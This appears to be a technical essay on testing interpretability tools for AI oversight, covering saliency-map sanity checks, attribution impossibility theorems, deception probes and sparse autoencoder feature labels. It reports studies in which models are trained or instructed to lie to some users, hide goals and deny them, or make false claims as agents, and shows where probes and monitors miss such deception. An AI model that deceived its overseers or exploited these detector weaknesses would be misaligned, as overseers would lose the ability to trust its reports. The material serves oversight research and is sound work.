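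The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the model's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above can either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. By Binder and colleagues' formula, with random positive and negative weights, the smaller activations will outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones at most about 3% of the time. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 categories still correlated with the original scores. If randomisation changes only part of the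 model's behaviour, a faithful map should change only partly too, so a method whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

Binder and colleagues also found that another test reverses the ranking. For 1,000 photographs, they replaced the regions rated highest in each map with blurred copies and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The blurring test is imperfect because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data, but it does test the trained model that people will use. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

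Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images used in the original tests partly explain the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network responds to its input in any sensible way, its map will highlight the digit, and so will a good map of a trained network. The similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence for or against the method.

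They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random network would not single out. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the right answer. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map of a random network covered both photographs. In other tasks, the network had to notice that the bottom half of a digit was missing, or to name a shape drawn next to a digit. Guided backpropagation gave correct maps there too, and passed the check as easily as the plain gradient.

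These results show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the model more than the 2018 study suggested. They don't show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs, where the earlier failures occurred. A map that stays the same for those photographs may be correct, but it isn't evidence of what the model has learned, as with the random networks in the previous section.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. The gradient methods then did worse. The other version doesn't compare maps directly. It measures how disordered the values in a map are, using the entropy ξ of their histogram, and calculates the relative increase after full randomisation:

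q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A good map should become more disordered when the model does, so q should be clearly positive. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the original recommendation. None of the ten methods was best across all four combinations of model and data, and all scored poorly. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked above GradCAM. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both repaired versions, which scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Every method they tried produced maps that changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them would pass a test that checked only for change.

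An attribution method that is sound on one model can fail on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to three systems that locate objects in photographs. In their scoring of 15 detections, each of the four methods scored 7 points on the detector EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation scored only 1 point on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has none of the units at which the method blocks negative signals, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

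A designer can also build a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the possible answers compete for each pixel, and zeroes out pixels that look irrelevant. The modified maps pass, and the change may well improve them, as the paper suggests, but passing doesn't prove that they are better.

If a map clearly fails a check on the overseer's own model and kind of input, the overseer has good reason to set it aside. Passing is weak evidence that the map is correct, and published rankings of attribution methods seem too unstable to rely on.

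### What a sound formula still cannot tell

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a related method, owe much of their popularity to their provable properties. Both are complete, which means that the values they assign to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Both are also linear, which means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

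An invented example with a single feature shows how. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal S(x) − S(b). Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant whose credit rating is 0.6, with a baseline of 0. Model A gives 0.5 at the baseline, then dips, and is rising steeply when it returns to 0.5 at the applicant's rating. The attribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, yet a slightly better rating would raise the score. Model B gives 0.1 at the baseline and is flat at 0.5 around the applicant's rating. The attribution is 0.4, yet a slightly better rating would change nothing. An applicant who used the attribution to judge whether a slightly better rating would help would be wrong in both cases.

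The theorem extends this to any number of features. Choose a feature and two ways in which the model might respond to it near the input, such as rising and falling. Any rule that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case, which is no better than guessing. If the rule correctly flags every falling model with a probability of at least 80%, it also flags some rising models with a probability of about 80% or more. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and makes up the difference elsewhere, so that both get the same attribution. It requires that the model can take such shapes, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline lies partly outside the neighbourhood in question.

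A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using eight data sets. They checked how well each method could show whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test used single pixels, which is a harsher test than using a whole region such as a bird's head.

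Despite the theorem, the attributions correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but people read them as answers to another question. For questions about how the output would change if the input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. The gradient is also reliable if the change is small enough.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two symptoms almost always occur together, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one, so a ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one of them. An overseer therefore can't assume that an attribution map still applies after developers retrain the model.

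Some researchers avoid the problem by building models that are easier to analyze. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) modifies a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and normally mixes their information at every layer. The modified version prevents most of the mixing, so the final score is exactly a sum of contributions from the patches, and the map displays those contributions. But the weight of each patch still depends on the other patches, so deleting one can change the contributions of the rest. The sum therefore doesn't fully predict the effect of a deletion.

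### The checks in order

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution maps to choices that nobody wrote down, so the checks begin with those.

1. Record the method, the answer the map explains, the baseline, and whether the display shows signs. Redraw the map with another reasonable baseline. The check fails if the highlights move and nobody can say why the first baseline was the right one.
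2. Put the map next to the output of an edge detector. A close match is not proof of a fault, but it means that the map's neat outlines are no evidence about the model.
3. Draw the map for a different answer, such as "dog" in place of "cat". If the two maps are the same, the map can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.
4. Randomise all the weights, several times, and compare the maps with and without signs and, where the formula has one, with and without the input multiplier. A clear failure is a random network whose map still picks out only the object of interest. A checkerboard or other regular pattern is also a warning, because it can keep the similarity score high for reasons unrelated to the object.
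5. Include a map of random numbers in any comparison of methods. If it scores as well as the real maps, the measure is rewarding noise.
6. Train a copy of the model on a task where the right region is known, like the espresso and the baboon. The check fails if the map highlights the region that has no bearing on the answer.
7. Change the highlighted parts of many inputs, change equally large parts elsewhere, and compare the effects on the model's answers. The map fails if the highlighted parts matter no more than the others.

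The hospital's tool might pass the first five checks. For the seventh, the overseer deletes "chest pain" and similar words from last month's messages, and the model sorts nearly all the messages as before. When the overseer deletes "Sent from mobile", the model moves most of the urgent messages to routine.

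## Checking a probe

The hospital's overseer could test a map by deleting words from the messages. Deleting words won't help detect whether a model is lying, because a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. Probes are attractive for such questions because they read the activations directly and take very little compute to run. But a probe can do well in training by finding any difference between two sets of activations, and there is nearly always one.

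### Training and scoring

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant, then the probe's score s and its estimate p of the probability that the property is present are

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. A computer then adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

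−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This quantity is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The weights of the model under study don't change. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a simpler version, the mass-mean probe, which needs no adjusting. Its w is the average activation of the deceptive examples minus the average activation of the truthful ones. A small neural network is a more powerful probe because it can detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses.

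For deception, the hard part is getting the labels. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They take about 200 factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert each one twice as the model's reply. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They average the activations over each reply and label the average according to the instruction. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true. The model writes none of these replies, so the training data contain no lies that the model told.

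The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A result near 0 means the probe separates lies from honest answers but ranks them the wrong way round.

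### Readable, computed, used

A probe's high score on new examples is evidence that someone can read the property from the activations. People often also take it as evidence for two stronger claims: that the model computed the property, and that the model uses it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much these claims can differ. In its experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every tested rival falsely. A probe could read the true bit perfectly from the fourth of the model's 42 layers onwards. But the prompt had stated the bit, so the activations might only have held a copy of it.

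In another version, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q", so the model had to work out the bit. Jayabahu instructed the model to lie to rivals in this version rather than training it to. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay is evidence that the model computed the bit rather than copying it.

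Jayabahu tested whether the model used the information the probe read by adding the probe's direction w to the activations at various strengths. In the reward-trained Gemma model, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed model, the direction from a worse truth probe changed the answers more than the direction from a better one. The test is crude because adding the same vector on every trial may only bias the model towards one answer, but the result gives no reason to assume that the direction that best predicts truth also has the most effect on the answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could predict a model's coming "True" or "False" under both honest and deceptive instructions, but states that this cannot prove what causes the answer.

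The evidence an overseer needs about a probe depends on the decision. An alarm for lies only has to detect them reliably in new conversations. To claim that the model knew its answer was false, the overseer needs evidence that the model had worked out the truth. Before trying to stop the lying by removing a direction from the activations, the overseer needs evidence that the model uses that direction.

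### Control tasks and selectivity

Even the weakest claim can fail, because the probe itself may have learned the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

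Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 intermediate numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it can also memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, a network probe did slightly better with the random labels (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help, but making the network much smaller did, with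 little loss of accuracy.

Selectivity can also show a difference between trained and untrained networks that accuracy barely registers. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word representations, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, which were harder to recover from the trained layer.

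Untrained networks also did well in *No Training Required*. Averaged over ten tasks, simple classifiers on random sentence encoders came within 1.7 points of classifiers on the trained encoder InferSent. They slightly beat classifiers on SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, although SkipThought used older word representations. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that an untrained network fell far behind the trained ones once the probe had less training data. A probe has less chance to memorise when it has fewer examples, so retraining it on a tenth or a hundredth of its data is an extra check that takes little compute.

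*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a fixed tag. "Love", for example, would always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it depends on the sentence. The best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so the task may be too unlike the real one to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the probe, which reflects the effort needed to extract the property as well as the final accuracy. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to try a simpler probe, but it doesn't prove that the property is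 missing.

The random labels should depend on whatever the probe might be exploiting, which in modern language models is often something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. A similar control for a deception probe would shuffle labels within each topic or type of conversation.

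### Probes for lies and deception

Truth probes can pass the comparison with random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Single words revealed the answer in the film reviews, but they probably could not here, because these statements assign animals to classes and their truth depends on how the words combine.

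High accuracy on familiar data is also common. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and their best probes told the two kinds of argument apart with over 90% accuracy. They then removed the direction a probe relied on and trained a new probe, and could repeat this about 20 times in one model and nearly 100 times in others before accuracy fell to chance. So there are many ways to separate deceptive from honest examples in one data set, and some may have little to do with deception.

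A deception probe's performance seems to depend mainly on how the researcher words the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

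The same study shows how much a probe's performance can drop on new data. Probes trained and tested on parts of the same deception data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets. A probe trained with the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689 across the ten, and scored only 0.374 on a set in which models under pressure contradict facts they know. Choosing the best specialised instruction pair for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they fear and train a probe for it, which seems reasonable where the threat is known in advance.

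*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined what earlier probes respond to. The researchers had three models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, each false answer followed a prompt to play a character and each true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt. Most of the eight earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could get these scores just by distinguishing the two prompts, so the researchers then placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another, trained on instruction pairs, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A third fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data had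 paired true and false replies to the same prompt, so the prompt could not reveal the label.

The researchers suspected that many probes track whether an answer obeys instructions, so they built a test in which obedience and truth conflict. The model must work out 7 + 6 and give its answer in square brackets. It can answer "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, between 0.032 and 0.393. The probe that had barely moved in the character test scored lowest. The exception scored 0.956 here, but 0.000 on a test in which the truth conflicted with a character's stated beliefs.

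These results depend partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when it is acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and that a probe shouldn't flag it. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character. The objection is weaker for the bracket test, which involves no character.

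They also trained their own probe, adding questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and 1.000 on all three tests of suspected confounds. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confounds, but the character test is fairer. There are probably other confounds to find. On the model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three confound tests but scored 0.171 on the character test.

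Jayabahu explains how a probe can learn the wrong thing without any sign of this in its training data. In the game with allies and rivals, the answer required of the model always matches the true bit for allies, so a probe trained only on allies might be reading either. On the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma model, such a probe scored 0.006 for truth when tested on rivals. The required answer for rivals is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The low truth score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals read the true bit from the same activations with a score of 1.000.

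The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled lies, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Still, a truth score below chance does not mean that the activations no longer encode the truth. Overseers also cannot tell from validation on honest examples whether a probe will fail on the rival trials. For one version of the prompt, two probes both classified the ally examples perfectly, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

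Instruction pairs raise a similar question, because the label records the instruction and the overseer wants to know about the lie. If the two instructions appear equally often, the share of cases in which the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree is

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. For a perfectly obedient model they always agree, and no test on such data can tell which of them the probe has learned.

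Jayabahu then inserted replies that stated no value for the bit, so none could be a lie. A probe trained on the instructions still separated these replies, with a score of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when both the wording and the game were new. An overseer who called this probe a lie detector could cite an excellent score, even though the data contained no lies. The experiment used a simple game and did not reproduce any published probe, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probe responds partly to whether a scenario is related to deception.

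The most encouraging results come from probes trained on much larger and more varied data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, balancing true and false cases and controlling for length. They trained four types of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once. All four types scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest when tested on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer falsely.

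Hollinsworth and colleagues also used eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be true of one model and false of another, so the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. Their probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of these models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. They give evidence that the last model may not believe it has the goal unless it sees an example of the behaviour. When it was given one, the score rose to 0.93. Their explanation may be right, but an overseer should be wary of excusing a probe's misses on the grounds that the model didn't believe it was lying.

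One of the eight models favoured a particular cloud provider, but only when its prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. A probe can therefore miss a goal if the overseer questions the model with a prompt that doesn't trigger it. It is unclear whether the probe works better than asking the model. The median score across the eight models was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for a baseline that uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it answered truthfully.

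Given these results, it is hard to argue that probes can't detect lies. But the results do not show whether the same probes would pass the bracket test, so an overseer still has to run similar tests on the probe being checked.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, but an overseer who uses the probe as an alarm has to choose one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, put them under pressure, and compared their reports with records of what they had done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such claims. It detected 7 of the 37 (18.9%) with a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

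The AUROC is a probe's average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which nobody would tolerate. Suppose a probe detects nothing at false-alarm rates below 2% and everything at rates of 2% or more. Its AUROC is 0.98, because the rates below 2% make up only a fiftieth of the average, but it is useless to an overseer who can accept a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

The 2% false alarm rate isn't directly comparable to the detection rate, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn and detections per run. A run in their benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, an honest run of that length would have about a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of triggering at least one. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare lies are. The detection rate is uncertain too, since 21 out of 37 is compatible with a true rate of about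 40 to 70%.

The source of the activations also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe may be useful for auditing transcripts, but its results are not evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it stays the same if every conversation in a new setting scores 5 points higher than before, but the old threshold may then flag every conversation. Researchers can address this by setting the threshold in advance. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a common procedure: run the probe on 1,000 ordinary chats, choose the threshold that flags 1% of them, and then measure how many deceptive answers exceed it.

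### The checks in order

1. **Random-weight baseline.** Rank the probe's score among those of new probes trained on many random-weight copies of the network. An unremarkable rank does not rule out using the probe as an alarm.
2. **Control task.** Assign random labels by word, topic, position or whatever else the probe could memorise, and train the same kind of probe on them. If it does nearly as well as on the real labels, use a simpler probe or fewer training examples and try again.
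3. **Shifted data.** Test the probe on instructions, topics and situations absent from its training data, using answers that the model wrote itself. Keep the probe fixed throughout, and look at the score on every data set, since an average of 0.689 can include a 0.374.
4. **Matched confounds.** List everything else that separates the two groups in the training data, such as the instruction, obedience or the character being played. Build examples in which each of these conflicts with the property, as in the bracket test. Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that read which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and the better text classifiers about 62%.
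5. **Fixed threshold.** Set the threshold on ordinary conversations from the intended use, and don't adjust it after seeing the test results. Report detections and false alarms for the same unit, such as a whole conversation, along with the number of cases behind each rate.

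## Checking the label given to a feature

Someone who trains a probe for deception has to decide in advance to look for it and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it might find something nobody thought to look for. But a language model or a researcher then has to label the autoencoder's features, and a label such as "deception" may be wrong. An overseer therefore has to check whether a feature reflects anything the model under study learned, and whether its label correctly describes what the feature responds to.

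### How an autoencoder computes its features

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths, and then uses z to compute a rebuilt activation x̂:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. In the simplest design, f replaces negative numbers with zero. The first equation is the encoder, which determines the inputs on which each feature is active. The second is the decoder, which gives each feature a fixed direction d, a list of numbers as long as x. The rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant:

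x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b₂

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets how heavily. Some designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

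Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8, or as 2 times the third, for a total strength of 2. Training therefore favours the third direction, even if the model under study had combined two separate concepts that lie along the first two directions.

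Researchers hope that the cheapest description will usually also be the true one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this hope to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in an activation by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The usual measure of success is the explained variance:

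explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. The measure is 0 if the autoencoder does no better than always outputting that average, and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

### Writing a label and scoring it

Korznikov and colleagues use a typical procedure. For each feature, they collect up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what the passages share. This description is the feature's label. They then assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini gets the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5.

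Heap and colleagues describe two common versions of this test. In detection, the grading model reads whole passages and picks out those containing a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the grading model decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, a language model predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes much more compute, so researchers tend to use the other two.

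Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes it look more precise than it is. Suppose a grader, given a feature's label, accepts 95% of the passages where the feature is active and 5% of those where it is inactive, for a score of 0.95. In ordinary text, the feature might be active in only one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the grader would then accept 95 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. If the accepted passages all fit the label, the feature is inactive on 98% of the text that its label describes. An overseer who used such a feature, labelled "threats", as an alarm would miss nearly all the threats, even though the label scored 0.95.

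Random passages are also easy to reject, because few of them come close to fitting the label. Vague labels can get respectable scores. Heap and colleagues show five passages for one feature from a late layer of a trained model, and all five mention the company Procter & Gamble. The feature's label, "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", doesn't mention the company, but its fuzzing AUROC was still 0.713.

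Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a formula that punishes the vaguest labels more heavily. If r₊ is the share of active passages that the grader accepts and r₋ the share of inactive passages that it rejects, then

score = 2r₊r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

A label like "common English words" may lead the grader to accept everything, so r₊ is 1 and r₋ is 0. Plain accuracy on a balanced test would be 0.5, but this score is 0.

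### High scores for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores can be used to distinguish a trained network from the random ones described earlier. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, trained autoencoders on several layers of each, and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and graded them.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped. Only the condition that replaced every word with fresh noise scored near chance. Heap and colleagues write that the gap between trained and randomised networks narrowed as models grew, and they cite an earlier study of one-layer networks in which label scores separated the two quite well. But they also describe the results as similar even for their smallest model, so it is unclear how reliably label scores can distinguish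 trained from randomised networks in small models.

The labels read much like those from a trained model. In a copy of Pythia with its starting weights, one feature's label described "papers" as written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. The passages that activate it most strongly all contain the word, but one is about abrasive papers coated with alumina (sandpaper). The feature responds to the word "papers", and the language model that wrote the label supplied the meaning. In another random network, a feature's label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. The three passages shown for that feature all contain "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

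Such features are easy to label because a random network still gives each token a consistent representation, and an autoencoder can devote a feature to a single token. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activity that fall on each token. H is 0 if all the activity falls on one token, and rises as the activity spreads out. In the trained models, H increased from layer to layer, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. Some trained-model features had both a high H and a high label score, so a single label covered them even though they responded to many different tokens. In the random networks, labels generally got worse as H rose.

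The two measures together are therefore better evidence than the label score alone, but they are still imperfect because H counts spellings. A feature for "dog" in twelve languages would have a high H, and so would a feature for twelve unrelated words, though the second should have a low label score. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average label score can't show that the features of trained models are meaningful, not that those features are meaningless.

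### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also build a test case in which they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, each with the correct number of features, and counted how many of the true directions each design recovered.

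In the simpler version of the test, every direction was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK found 99.9% of them. In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found only 7 to 9%.

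The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common directions, which explains how an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most directions. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity. This is a particular problem for oversight, since the behaviour an overseer most wants to catch may be rare. The artificial data are simpler than real activations because the directions occur independently of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make the task harder. They also warn against choosing TopK based on these results, because its advantage did not carry over to a real language model.

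Nobody has a list of the true directions in real activations. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared normal autoencoders with versions with random parts, mostly using the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One version had a frozen decoder, so each feature kept the random direction it started with. A softer version let the directions move, but only within a limited angle of where they started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A third version had a frozen encoder, so the inputs that activated each feature were largely random, although training could still adjust the threshold.

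The softer version had an average label score of 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that high scores do not require meaningful features. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 restricted directions could reach a given concept's direction is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

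This argument seems too strong. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in an activation of 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. More importantly, a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in this version. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for labels, and its scores were clearly worse, with only about 30% of features above 0.7.

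The other measures in the study also favour normal training somewhat more than the headline suggests. Korznikov and colleagues repeated these measures, but not the label scores, with three random seeds. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons on two practical tasks. Still, even 30% is a lot of well-scoring labels for features whose activity patterns nobody trained. Some of these labels name quite abstract things, so an overseer who finds a few impressive features while browsing an autoencoder has learned little about the rest.

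### Testing whether the label names the right thing

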